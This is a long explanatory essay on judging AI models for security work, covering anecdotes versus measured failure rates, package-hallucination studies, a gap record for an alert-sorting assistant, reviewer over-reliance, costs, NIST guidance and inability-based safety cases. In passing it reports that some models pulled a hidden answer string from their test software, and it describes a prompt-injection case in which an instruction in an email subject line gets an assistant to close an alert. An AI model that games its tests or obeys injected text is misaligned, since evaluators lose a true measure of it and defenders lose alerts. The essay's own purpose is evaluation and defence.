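If a vendor claims that its assistant never closes an alert about an administrator's account, one verified case of it doing so refutes the claim. The same case hardly supports the claim that the assistant can't handle such alerts, because an assistant that gets 99 out of 100 right will also make this mistake eventually.

A success has the opposite effect. If someone claims that a model can't find flaws in web applications, one real flaw it found refutes them. That one find doesn't show that the model finds flaws reliably, since it may have missed fifty others.

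A success shows ability only if the model solved the task itself, so the runs in which Koyalwar's models took the hidden string from the testing software don't count. A model may also have seen the answer in training, picked it up from a hint in the question, or guessed. On a yes-or-no question, a guess is right about half the time. Failures need the same scrutiny, because a broken task or a missing tool can also cause them.

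People also use "can't" loosely. A manager who says language models can't sort alerts probably means she couldn't depend on one to do it, and a single success doesn't refute that. Before exchanging examples, the two sides should agree on what success rate they are arguing about.

### What an anecdote leaves out

Suppose people ask a model a million security questions a day, and it gives a ridiculous answer to one in 1,000. That makes 1,000 ridiculous answers a day, of which perhaps the ten funniest circulate online. If the developer makes the model ten times more reliable, it will still give 100 a day, enough for ten to circulate. Someone who judged the model by the answers she saw online wouldn't notice the improvement.

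The figures are invented, but real anecdotes have the same problem. People share striking cases and rarely say how many ordinary ones they saw first. Without that number, a reader can't tell whether the model fails constantly or failed once in a month of use.

Often the reader doesn't know which model failed. A screenshot may show only a product's name, and the developer can replace the model behind that product at any time. It may also leave out earlier parts of the conversation, including instructions that caused the error. And it shows only one wording of the question, when a slightly different wording might have produced a correct answer.

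Finally, anecdotes keep circulating after the model they describe is no longer in use. A vendor's impressive demonstration has all of these faults too, so the company should judge success stories just as carefully.

### How many failures it takes

If a model succeeds at a task with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that it fails *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A model that succeeds 5% of the time therefore has about a 60% chance of failing ten attempts in a row, but about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 60 attempts. An evaluator who stopped after ten attempts would probably conclude, wrongly, that the model couldn't do the task.

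The calculation also works in reverse. After *n* failures and no successes, the evaluator can calculate the highest true success rate at which such a run of failures would still be unsurprising. With 95% confidence, this upper limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives the formula for small medical trials in which no patient suffers a particular side effect. Here, the model's success takes the place of the side effect.

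| Failed attempts, with no successes | 95% upper limit on the success rate | Chance that a model with a 5% success rate would do this |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 10 | 26% | 60% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 4.6% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 0.6% |

The first row shows the typical anecdote, a single failure. It is compatible with a success rate of up to 95%, so it rules out almost nothing. An evaluator who wants to show that the success rate is below 1% needs 299 failures in a row.

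The formula also applies when the rare event is an error, such as a forbidden closure.

These limits don't account for the quality of the attempts. When a study reports that a treatment caused no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells medical reviewers to ask how many patients the researchers studied, for how long, and how thoroughly they looked for harm. Similarly, a hundred failed attempts by a model without the right tools show only that it rarely succeeds without them. Project Naptime showed that Meta's near-zero scores on memory flaws came from models tested without the right tools.

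Repeating a test adds less information when the attempts aren't independent and tend to give the same result. Suppose half of all reasonable wordings of a request make a model succeed every time, and the other half make it fail every time. The model's overall success rate is 50%, but an evaluator who picks one wording and repeats it ten times has an even chance of seeing ten failures. If the attempts were independent, a model with the same success rate would fail all ten only about once in 1,000 such tests.

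If an evaluator makes ten attempts at each of ten tasks and all 100 fail, the upper limit on the model's success rate depends on how the attempts are related. If they are independent, the limit is 3% at 95% confidence. If a model that fails a task once will always fail it, the evaluator has only ten observations, and the limit is 26%. The evaluator can't tell from the results which limit is closer to the truth, because 100 failures are consistent with both assumptions. It is safer to report the limit for ten observations, and better to use more tasks with fewer attempts at each.

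An average success rate can mislead in a similar way. A model that always solves one of 20 tasks and never solves the others has a success rate of 5%, but 60 attempts at one of the other 19 tasks will all fail. From those failures, the evaluator can draw conclusions about that task but not about the whole set.

If the scaffold shows the model its earlier errors, the tenth attempt may also be much more likely to succeed than the first. Ten failures by a model that started afresh each time won't predict how it performs with that feedback.

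### Old failures cited against new models

*The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021) uses "underclaiming" for statements that make the best current systems sound less capable than they are. Its examples come from research on language, but anyone who follows arguments about AI in security would find them familiar.

In 2017, Jia and Liang altered the passages in a reading test in ways that fooled software but not people. The best system they tested scored 81 on the original test and 39 on the harder of two altered versions. By 2019, a newer system scored 69 on that version, roughly halving the errors. Researchers still cited the 2017 result as a general fact. In 2020, for instance, Linzen cited it to support a claim about "current deep learning systems".

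New papers often describe old models. Bowman randomly sampled ten papers on how language models work from a 2021 conference. None covered a model released after summer 2019, and the median gap between a model's release and the analysis was nearly three years. Ten papers are a small sample, and a similar check of a later conference found a gap of two years. Even a two-year gap can lead a reader to compare the newest models' successes with much older models' failures without realising it.

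Bowman also criticises the use of test sets that contain only cases some model got wrong. That model necessarily scores 0% on them, and similar models will tend to do badly too, whatever their general ability. The company could easily make this mistake. If its analysts save every alert the assistant misjudges, they can use the collection to check whether a change has fixed the errors. But a score of 20% on it wouldn't mean that the assistant misjudges 80% of all alerts.

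Bowman accepts that companies' hype about their products is a serious problem but argues that underclaiming also does harm. People who run a system and see that it works will stop trusting researchers who told them it couldn't, and may then ignore accurate warnings about its harms. An analyst who has heard that language models can't read logs, and then sees one do it well, may pay less attention when someone warns her about empty searches.

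Bowman recommends that anyone who reports a failure say what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best available, and whether someone designed the test to trick it. Bowman asks this only of failures, arguing that researchers try to carry successes over to the next generation of models and to eliminate failures.

Some weaknesses in language models disappear within months and others persist, so an old anecdote is a reason to test again. It is reasonable to expect newer models to have fewer weaknesses in general, but that doesn't justify assuming that any particular one has gone.

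### Failing at a task and being unable to do it

Even when the model is current and the failure is real, the model may have had the ability it failed to show. Cognitive scientists distinguish what a system knows or can do (competence) from what it does on a given occasion (performance). Firestone (2020) argues in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that people who interpret machines' failures have neglected this distinction.

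A native English speaker may say "I swimmed yesterday" by accident, although she knows the correct form. If she speaks only English, she will also fail to understand Mandarin, because she never learned it. Both are failures at a language task, but only the second shows that she lacks knowledge.

To tell whether a failure comes from missing knowledge or from an obstacle to showing it, researchers remove the suspected obstacle and see whether the failure remains. Babies drop their toys as if they expected them to float. They might not know that objects fall, but they also have poor control of their hands. When researchers showed them objects that seemed to hang in the air, the babies stared for longer, as if surprised, so they did know that objects fall, even though their ordinary behaviour hadn't shown it.

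Removing the obstacle can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees can't make the sounds of human speech, so researchers raised one among people who taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar. His failure to master grammar in sign language was much better evidence about chimpanzees' capacity for language than the silence of chimpanzees who had only heard speech.

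*On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* makes a similar point about language models, citing work by Hu and Frank showing that extra demands in a task can hide what a model can do. The tight turn limit in the early InterCode-CTF tests was one such demand.

Firestone's proposals for fair comparisons include placing people under the machine's constraints, as the company does when an expert checks whether a task is solvable. The same check takes little effort to apply to an anecdote. If a senior analyst who sees only what the model saw also gives the wrong verdict, missing information probably explains the failure better than a weakness specific to the model.

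When a model fails a test, its supporters can always suggest another obstacle that kept it from using an ability it has. If that explanation were always accepted, no test could count against the model, so evaluators should ask the supporters to name the obstacle, then remove it and test again. If the model still fails after a fair number of such changes, the case that it lacks the ability becomes strong, though never conclusive.

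Philosophers have often held that someone can do a thing if she would succeed when she tried. An evaluator can check for something close to trying in a model without settling what goes on inside it. If the model is really judging whether an alert shows an attack, its verdict should change when the evaluator replaces the incriminating log record with a harmless one, but not when the evaluator changes only the employee's name.

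This check is also useful for successes. A model that escalates every alert will get all the attacks right, but its verdict won't change when the evidence does, so its successes don't show that it can recognise attacks. A refusal doesn't count as an attempt, which is another reason to record refusals separately from failures.

The company deploying the assistant should care mainly about performance, because a wrongly closed alert helps an intruder even if the model would have recognised the attack with better instructions. Competence matters more to anyone assessing misuse, which is why misuse tests need so much elicitation.

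### When one incident is enough to act on

Safety engineers have good reasons to take single incidents seriously before anyone has counted the failures. *Categorizing errors in high‐reliability organizations* describes how organisations in fields such as nuclear energy and aviation treat near misses, errors that happened to do no harm, as early warnings. They investigate each one because the next might cause a disaster, and several disasters could happen before they had enough data for a reliable failure rate.

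Security teams work in much the same way when a researcher demonstrates a flaw in a product. An attacker will look for the flaw and use it deliberately, so how often users would run into it by accident is a poor measure of the danger.

A single failure matters more when an attacker can exploit it. Suppose the assistant reads an instruction hidden in the subject line of an email, obeys it, and closes the alert. One verified case is enough reason to stop the assistant from closing alerts that contain text from outsiders until the company has a fix. Whether the trick works once in 50 attempts or once in 5,000 matters less than usual, because an attacker can keep trying and then reuse the wording that worked. No attacker benefits from a clumsy sentence in a report, so the company can wait to see how common such sentences are.

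A single incident can also reveal a kind of failure that no benchmark contains, because people write test cases only for errors they have thought of. For example, one of Koyalwar's models left an exposed password out of its report, but the scoring rule counted that run as a success.

However, an incident reveals much less about how to fix a language model than about how to fix an ordinary program. If a program mishandles an input, a programmer can usually find the faulty lines and correct them. *Capabilities for Better ML Engineering* (2022) points out that developers expect a trained model to make occasional mistakes, and recommends measuring a failure rate for each kind of behaviour instead of calling the model "buggy" after one error. An incident can justify an immediate precaution, but a new instruction that fixes the case in the anecdote may leave nearly identical cases unfixed. The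 company has to test those too, and count the failures, to find out whether the fix worked.

### Turning an anecdote into a test

Suppose the company's analysts also want the assistant to write short scripts, and one of them forwards an old blog post, *Can you trust ChatGPT's package recommendations?* (2023). In it, Lanyado, then at the security firm Vulcan Cyber, reported that ChatGPT sometimes recommended software packages that didn't exist.

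A package is ready-made code that programmers download by name from a public registry, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. If a model invents a package name, the download usually fails, but if an attacker has already registered that name, the programmer installs the attacker's code. SiliconANGLE's *New report warns of cybersecurity risks in generative AI technology* (2023) relayed the warning that hackers could "easily" use ChatGPT to spread malicious packages. The company can't tell from the word "easily" how often the model invents a name or how often anyone would install the package.

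The company should first try to reproduce the failure by putting the question from the post to its own assistant several times, in a new conversation each time. If the assistant invents a package, the company knows that the problem isn't confined to ChatGPT in 2023. If it doesn't, the assistant may still have the problem, because an error that occurs 5% of the time will fail to appear in ten attempts about 60% of the time. The company should therefore carry on to the next step either way.

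The company should then change the wording and the task. *Importing Phantoms* (2025) lists seven forms of request that can be used with many tasks and programming languages. One asks for code to do a task, another asks for five libraries that do it, and two mention the user's gender or race. The request for five libraries is useful because a model may invent some when only two exist.

*When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) describes HFUZZER, an automatic method for finding failures that generates varied coding tasks to provoke models into inventing Python packages. Such a tool can show the company which kinds of request cause failures, but the share of its requests that fail doesn't measure the failure rate in ordinary use, for the same reason that the analysts' collection of misjudged alerts doesn't.

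**Counting failures over a defined set of cases shows how often they occur.** In an early count, described in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, Lanyado used 457 questions on more than 40 subjects. GPT-3.5 Turbo recommended at least one invented package in response to almost 30% of them. Allowing only for random variation, the rate for questions like these is between about 26% and 34%. This is far more useful than the original anecdote, although it describes only one old model.

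Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025), in *Package Hallucinations*, studied a much larger sample of 576,000 pieces of code from 16 models. On average, commercial models invented 5.2% of the packages they mentioned and open-source models invented 21.7%. These figures don't show that models had improved since Lanyado's count, because Lanyado counted questions whose answers included at least one invented package, while Spracklen and colleagues counted package mentions. An answer that mentions several packages has several chances to include an invented one, so Lanyado's method tends to give a higher rate.

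The measured rate also depends on the rules for what counts as an invented package. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that eight models writing Python invented packages at an average rate of 24.7%. The rate would have been 32.3% if the researchers had counted modules that come with Python, which nobody needs to download, as invented. The 24.7% average doesn't mean that the leading models of 2026 invent a quarter of their packages, because the eight included very small models such as Qwen-1.5b.

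**Testing a current model.** In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) put the questions from the Spracklen study to five newer models in April 2026 and collected nearly 200,000 answers. The last column below is calculated from the two before it.

| Model | Package mentions that were invented | Answers with an invented package | Questions with no usable answer | Usable answers with an invented package |
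|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6% | 2.3% | 1.3% | 2.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.1% | 2.8% | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.8% | 3.4% | 8.1% | 3.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.8% | 2.7% | 2.0% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.0% | 2.2% | 31.5% | 3.1% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the worst rate per package mention and the best rate per answer, largely because it gave no usable answer to almost a third of the questions. A company could make either model look better by choosing which rate to report.

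The weakness in the 2023 anecdote was therefore still present three years later, so dismissing the anecdote because of its age would have been a mistake. The 30% figure did not hold, though, as all five models fell between the best result in the Spracklen study, 3.59%, and its average for commercial models.

Churilov also had to correct earlier versions of the paper, which had relied on out-of-date package lists and counted some correct code as wrong because a package's name in the registry can differ from its name in a script. Checking the names against the live registries lowered every model's rate of invented packages by about a fifth. The models also invented a smaller share of packages on two sets of real questions from programmers (2.3% and 3.1%) than on two sets written by a language model (4.8% and 5.4%).

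The company should therefore test the model on its analysts' own requests. It could take their last 300 requests for scripts, without picking out the difficult ones, and count an answer as a failure if it tells the analyst to install a package that doesn't exist. It should check the package names on the day the model answers, because someone might register an invented name later and make the answer look correct. If 9 of the 300 answers fail, the failure rate is 3%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.6% to 5.6%. If none fail, the rate is probably below 1%.

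That rate still doesn't measure how often an analyst would install something malicious. Churilov found that people had registered only about 1% of the invented names within six months. But there is some danger, because at least 23 of the names that models suggested had hosted malware in the past.

The company might ask a second model to confirm that each package exists. This would probably catch many of the errors, since 81% of the invented names in the Spracklen study came from only one of the 16 models. But all five models in Churilov's study invented the same 104 names, and a second model could easily approve one of those. Checking the registry wouldn't be enough either, because an attacker may have registered the invented name. It would be safer to let analysts install packages only from a list that someone at the company has reviewed.

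## Measuring the gap and setting the limits of deployment

Once the company has the test scores, it must decide what the assistant may do. It can do this with a gap record, a table with one row per task, where each row ends in one of three decisions. "Act alone" means the assistant's output takes effect without anyone checking it first. "Act with review" means a person approves each output first. "Do not use" means people or ordinary software do the task.

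### The gap record

Here is part of a record for the company's assistant, with invented results.

| Task | Required | Measured (95% interval) | Cause of failure | Consequence | Who would notice | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain a command | 95% not misleading | 294 of 300, or 98% (96–99%) | Rare commands | An analyst decides on a false basis | A senior analyst, sometimes | Act alone |
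| Interpret empty searches | No errors in 100 cases | 9 errors, or 9% (5–16%) | It takes "no records" to mean "no attack" | A real attack looks harmless | Nobody | Do not use; software passes these alerts to a person |
| Close or escalate alerts | 95% of attack alerts escalated | 176 of 200, or 88% (83–92%) | Most misses involve two alert types whose logs it can't search | An intruder keeps access | Nobody, until the damage shows | People sort the two types; act with review on the rest |
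| Write notes | 95% omit nothing critical | 45 of 50, or 90% (79–96%) | It drops details from long logs | The investigation starts with a fact missing | The analyst, if she opens the records | Act with review |

The assistant falls short if the whole interval lies below the required level, as it does for closing alerts, and meets the requirement if the whole interval lies above it, as it does for explanations. The interval for notes includes the required 95%, so 50 cases were too few to tell. The company should treat an unclear result as a failure for now, because a few more weeks of review usually do less harm than trusting an assistant that isn't good enough.

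The cause of failure comes from the diagnosis after the test run, and it determines which remedy is worth paying for.

Two tasks with the same error rate can need different limits, depending on who, if anyone, would notice an error. An analyst reads every explanation from the assistant and may spot a wrong one, but nobody looks at an alert that the assistant has closed.

### The alert-sorting row in detail

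The third row uses rounder figures than the earlier calculation of a requirement. The company receives 1,000 alerts a day, 10 of them from real attacks, and wants the assistant to escalate 95% of the attack alerts. In the test, it escalated 176 of 200, or 88%. A shortfall this large is unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of test cases. At that rate, the assistant would wrongly close an average of 1.2 attack alerts a day.

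The model also escalates 8% of the 990 harmless alerts that arrive each day, which is about 79 false alarms. Adding the 8.8 real attacks it escalates brings the total to 88 a day. Nine in ten of these would be false, but analysts would still have far fewer alerts to read than the original 1,000.

Suppose the alerts fall into ten equally common types, and each type supplied 20 of the 200 attack cases. The assistant missed 18 of the 40 attacks in two types, sign-ins to cloud services and changes to mailbox rules, but only 6 of the other 160. The company therefore sends every alert of these two types straight to its analysts. If the analysts catch every attack among them, the overall catch rate on the test cases rises to 194 of 200, or 97%.

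The interval around 97% runs from about 94% to 99%, so it includes values below the requirement. Writing 97% in the record and letting the assistant close the remaining alerts alone would therefore be a mistake.

The company also picked the two types after seeing the results, which biases the 97% upward. Even if the assistant were equally good at all ten types, chance would spread the 24 misses unevenly, and the worst two types would have eight or nine on average. Removing those two would raise the score from 88% to about 92%, even though the assistant had no particular weakness in them. The two types the company removed had 18 misses, far more than chance would produce, so the assistant almost certainly has trouble with them. But it may also have been lucky on the other eight, and its rate on new cases of those types will probably be somewhat below 97%.

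To test the new arrangement, the company needs fresh attack cases that played no part in choosing the two types. If the arrangement again catches 97%, the company needs about 460 cases for the confidence interval to lie entirely above 95%. If the true rate is 97%, it needs about 800 cases for an 80% chance of that result. Collecting that many real attacks would take 80 days, so the company will have to plant some test attacks or keep reviewing closures while it waits.

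### What reviewers catch

The 97% catch rate includes every attack that reaches an analyst, even those the analyst then misses. If analysts recognise 85–90% of the real attacks they investigate, as *SIR-Bench* reports for experienced analysts, they will catch 165 to 175 of the 194, or 82–87% of all attacks. With the same analysts, the whole system would catch at most 90% even if the assistant were perfect.

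The company therefore has to define in the requirement when an attack counts as caught. A 95% target is reasonable for the assistant if an attack counts once it reaches a person. If someone must also act on it, the company can't reach 95% by improving the assistant alone.

This calculation also assumes that analysts judge alerts as well with the assistant's advice as without it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. Studies in aviation and monitoring have found that people overlook problems a system fails to flag and act on its wrong advice. There is evidence of the same bias when people use AI to make decisions, including medical diagnoses. Its size seems to vary with the task, the interface and how much people are held accountable.

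People can also trust a system too little. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), summarising earlier research, notes that false alarms often lead people to stop using an automated aid. If nine in ten escalations are false, an analyst may begin to dismiss them out of habit. In alert sorting, too much trust and too little both let attacks through, because the analyst either accepts a wrong closure or rejects a correct escalation.

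In *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025), people did better overall on security tasks with a language model's help. However, some abandoned a correct first answer because the model was confidently wrong, and others ignored correct advice, often because it was unclear or tentative. In *ContextBuddy* (2025), an AI aid for checking alerts raised non-experts' accuracy by 21.1% and cut their time by 24%, although in a few cases accepting a suggestion led to a worse decision.

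These overall gains don't show that people will catch the assistant's mistakes. If the assistant is right about most alerts, agreeing with it will improve most people's average score, even if they agree just as readily when it is wrong. The company needs reviewers mainly for the alerts the assistant gets wrong, so it has to measure their accuracy on those alerts separately.

Asking the assistant to explain itself may not help much. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), people predicted incomes and reoffending with advice from an AI model. Adding an analysis written by a language model did not significantly change their accuracy or how often they followed wrong advice. These tasks are very different from security work, and a non-significant result doesn't prove there was no effect. But *Trusting the Tool* also cites research in which explanations increased over-reliance, though they reduced it when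 checking the output was easier than doing the task alone. A link to the exact log record is therefore probably more useful to an analyst than a persuasive explanation.

There is little direct evidence about analysts' decisions on alerts. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) reports that few studies examine how signals such as a confidence score affect escalation, especially where one kind of error does more harm than the other. Practitioners interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* ranked over-reliance on models as a greater concern than models making things up. That study leaves to future work a comparison of junior and senior analysts under time pressure, with and without a model's help.

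The company can run a small version of that comparison itself. It would take 120 attack alerts that the assistant wrongly recommended closing, mix them into the ordinary queue, and hide the recommendation on a random half. Suppose analysts catch 54 of the 60 alerts without the recommendation and 42 of the 60 with it. The wrong advice would then have lowered their catch rate by 20 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6 to 34 points. The company would have to tell its analysts about such tests in advance and make sure that none of the planted alerts sets off a real response.

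If the drop is large, analysts can make their own decision before they see the assistant's recommendation. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which deciding first reduced over-reliance. Deciding first also loses much of the time the assistant was meant to save, so the company might require it only for the alerts where a missed attack would do the most harm.

### Ways to close the gap

Narrowing the system's scope, for example by sending two alert types to people, is usually the quickest remedy, and the company can reverse it later.

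A more cautious version leaves the final decision entirely to the analyst. In *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, researchers watched analysts in a working SOC and saw that they spent much of their time collecting evidence from separate systems, while the final decision depended on local knowledge. The team built an assistant that gathers the evidence and drafts the report. Two researchers who worked in the SOC used it first. After several revisions, the team offered it to experienced analysts for the last four months of the study. Its use was voluntary, and the team told analysts to treat its output as support for a decision.

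This is a sensible way to introduce a system, but the company couldn't assume it would get the same results. Experienced volunteers are probably harder to mislead than its own analysts, most of whom are junior. The researchers also waited until they felt comfortable relying on the output to close tickets. Someone may well feel comfortable after seeing an assistant get 50 cases right in a row, but its error rate could still be as high as about 6%.

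Better tools or data make sense when the assistant lacks evidence that people have. In the example, analysts can search the cloud and email logs, but the assistant can't. Giving it access might remove the weakness, and people would no longer have to read every alert of those two types. A better structure can also help a lot without a change of model, as it did in the system Tsegai and colleagues rebuilt, although that system also sent more alerts to analysts. Any such change creates a new system, so the company has to test all ten types again in case the assistant has become worse at some of them.

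A specialised model may help when the cause is missing security knowledge. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (Weerawardhena, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) describes one from the network company Cisco. The team trained a small, freely available general model further on security texts, then taught it to follow instructions. It beat the general model on tests of knowledge about threats, and on one of these tests it also beat a general model almost nine times its size.

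The results are weak evidence of how well a model sorts alerts, because Cisco's own analysis found that the usual security benchmarks cover a lot of application security but little of security operations. Some scores may also be inflated. One public training set was built from a benchmark's own tasks, and Cisco found that it overlapped with more than 70% of the questions in two parts of that benchmark. In the example, a specialised model wouldn't help much because it couldn't search the missing logs either.

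A specialised model could be more useful if refusals are the problem. Weerawardhena and colleagues say that strict safeguards often make commercial models less useful for security work. But the company should first count the refusals in its own test.

Review works best when a reviewer can spot errors quickly. An analyst can compare a five-line note with the records in a minute or two. Properly reviewing a decision to close an alert is harder, because confirming that the alert is harmless can take as long as investigating it from the beginning. Analysts who approve each closure in a minute are mostly relying on the evidence the assistant selected.

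The company can also decide not to deploy the assistant, which is the right choice if nobody would notice its errors and no remedy reduces them to an acceptable level. However, the company should compare the assistant with its current process, which may also fall short of the requirement. If its analysts have time to read only half of the 1,000 alerts, they may well leave more than 1.2 attacks unread each day, even if they pick the most worrying alerts first.

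A manager could fairly argue on these grounds for deploying an assistant that fails its test. If she is right, the requirement was too strict, and she should lower it openly and record her reasons. If she deployed the assistant but left the requirement at 95%, the other requirements in the record would look optional too.

### Counting the running cost

*Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) measured what models achieve for the money spent on them. Its defensive test used 31 questions about two recorded incidents from a public competition run by Splunk, which sells log-search software. Models could search the logs freely and make a limited number of lookups outside them, some of which cost money. Each model answered every question in three separate runs.

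| Model | Share of points | Searches and other tool calls | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.9% | 603 | $0.31 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 309 | $0.34 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 1,481 | $0.61 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 73.0% | 4,450 | $0.47 |

The last column shows each model's total cost divided by its 93 attempts. The most accurate model was also the cheapest to run. It made far fewer tool calls than GPT-5.5 or DeepSeek v4 Flash, but about twice as many as Claude Fable 5.

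The researchers ran the same models on the Cybench puzzles and concluded that a larger budget helps attack more reliably than defence. The results for Claude Opus 4.8 support this, as raising its budget above 80 cents per task increased its score by 18.8 percentage points on the puzzles and 2.6 points on the investigations. But GPT-5.5 showed the opposite pattern, gaining 2.6 points on the puzzles and 6.9 on the investigations.

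Another of their results can't show whether more spending would have helped DeepSeek v4 Flash. Doubling the model's spending limit from $2.10 to $4.20 a question raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%, but its total spending fell slightly, from $43.50 to $39.29, and 14 of its 93 attempts ended because they reached a separate limit on the number of messages. The spending limit evidently wasn't what held the model back.

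A company also shouldn't copy these scores into its gap record. The dataset dates from 2017, and some models seem to have memorized parts of it. Without access to the logs, but given the answers to earlier questions as in the full test, Claude Opus 4.8 still earned 74.8% of the points and Claude Fable 5 earned 19.9%. A model that has partly memorized an answer also needs fewer searches to confirm it, so contamination may have lowered some models' costs as well as raised their scores.

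Kassianik and colleagues also measured GPT-5.6 Sol at 91.4% on the investigations in one set of runs and at 78.8% in another set, run after OpenAI had verified their account. They don't attribute the drop to the verification, because other things may have changed between the runs. The gap record should therefore include the date and account type, as well as the model version and provider.

Tsegai and colleagues note that their costs leave out the time analysts spend reviewing a model's work. For the company, that time is most of the bill. The assistant would cost $110 a day at 11 cents an alert, the cost of their rebuilt system. If a full check by an analyst costs $25, the 88 daily escalations would cost $2,200.

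The next table compares four arrangements, again with invented figures. It assumes that harmless alerts divide evenly among the ten types, that a quick approval costs $2.50 and stops half the wrong closures, and that analysts make no mistakes on alerts they check in full. It leaves out the cost of the model.

| Arrangement | Full checks a day | Cost of analysts' time a day | Attacks closed by mistake a day | Cost per extra attack caught, compared with the row above |
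|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant sorts everything | 88 | $2,200 | 1.2 | – |
| People sort two types, and the assistant sorts the rest | 271 | $6,800 | 0.3 | $5,100 |
| The same, with a quick approval of every closure | 271 | $8,600 | 0.15 | $12,000 |
| People check everything | 1,000 | $25,000 | 0 | $109,000 |

Sending two types to people is worthwhile if a missed attack costs more than about $5,100 on average, which most companies would accept. Checking everything in full is worthwhile only if the average loss is above $109,000. Whether quick approvals are worthwhile depends on how many mistakes they stop, which the company can measure by testing its reviewers. If analysts stop a tenth of wrong closures instead of half, each extra attack caught costs about $61,000.

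Because checks cost so much more than the model, a cheaper model may cost the company more overall. Schmidt and colleagues compare models from one older family and report that a version with 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) used about a sixth of the memory of a version with about 110 billion. It also finished the same test in 6 seconds instead of 102, but its average score was about half as high. For the company's assistant, reducing false escalations from 8% of harmless alerts to 7% would save about ten checks, or $250, a day, which is more than twice the model's daily cost. A small model is a better choice for a narrow task that it does well, or where the data can't leave the company's own machines.

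### Where NIST's frameworks fit

A company that already follows official guidance on risk can fit the gap record into that guidance. The best-known American guidance on AI risk is NIST's voluntary *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)*, released in January 2023. It groups the work under four functions called govern, map, measure and manage. "Govern" applies to the whole organisation, while a company can apply the other three to a single system.

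For the alert assistant, the statement of purpose and the task list belong under "map", and the tests and intervals under "measure". The remedies and the choice among the three decisions belong under "manage". "Govern" covers matters not settled in the record, such as who may lower a requirement and who can switch the assistant off. According to NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the actions under these functions are neither a checklist nor necessarily a sequence, so a company can't show its assistant is safe by ticking them off. The framework also doesn't specify what share of attacks an assistant should catch.

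NIST is revising the framework but still offers version 1.0. NIST notes that the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told it to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Those changes alone wouldn't affect how the gap record fits the framework. In April 2026, NIST also published a concept note for a version aimed at critical infrastructure, such as power and water. Operators of that infrastructure may want to wait for the details.

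The other relevant document is closer to the company's problem but less finished. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a general guide to managing security risks, to AI. NIST published a preliminary draft in December 2025, took comments until 30 January 2026 and held three working sessions in April and May. Its *Cyber SI Profile* page still lists the status as reviewing comments. The page has a new name because an executive order requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", according to Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*. The next step is a fuller public draft, so a company shouldn't yet write the profile's wording into contracts or policies.

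NIST's preliminary draft of the Cyber AI Profile covers the security of AI systems, the use of AI in defence, and attacks that use AI. According to Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile*, the draft adds considerations for each area under each of the framework's outcomes and proposes a priority from 1 to 3. The company's assistant falls mainly under defence, where the draft stresses human oversight. The assistant itself also needs protection, since an attacker who controlled it could close alerts.

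The gap record's question about who would notice an error matches one of the draft's recommendations. According to Goodwin Procter's *AI Risk Meets Cyber Governance* (2026), the draft advises making sure that the relevant teams know which business outcomes rely on AI, can assess its decisions, and can respond to its errors. A company that has answered "nobody" to that question for a task hasn't yet done this for that task.

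The Cybersecurity Framework also has organisations describe their current and target states, which is much like comparing a measured level with a required one. In August 2026, NIST published a draft guide to using AI for this work. MeriTalk's *NIST Drafts Guide for Using AI in Cyber Framework Assessments* describes how a model could draft the description of the current state from documents and interview notes and record the gaps it finds. According to the guide, qualified staff should always review the result. Reviewers could still miss a gap that the model left out, so someone should list the main gaps independently before reading the draft.

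## Arguing from a model's weaknesses to low misuse risk

A developer who makes an inability argument treats a model's low score on attacking tasks as a reason to release it with few precautions, whereas the company with too many alerts takes a low score as a reason to restrict its assistant.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets this argument out in full as a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. Engineers already write safety cases for nuclear plants, railways and aircraft. A developer could also base one on safeguards that stop the model from doing harm, which the paper calls control, or on evidence that the model will behave well although it could do harm, which the paper calls trustworthiness. Arguing that the model is unable to do harm is simpler because it requires no evidence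 about safeguards or good behaviour.

### From "no unacceptable risk" to a test result

The top claim is that releasing the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. That is too broad to test, so Goemans and colleagues break it into narrower claims.

The case divides attacks into known and new kinds. A developer can list the known kinds and test for them. It can't test for attacks that nobody has thought of, so it promises to watch for them after release, revise the case if they appear, and take the system offline in an emergency. This part of the case therefore relies on these promises rather than on the model's inability. It also works badly for an open-weight model, whose trained network anyone can download, because the developer can't recall the copies.

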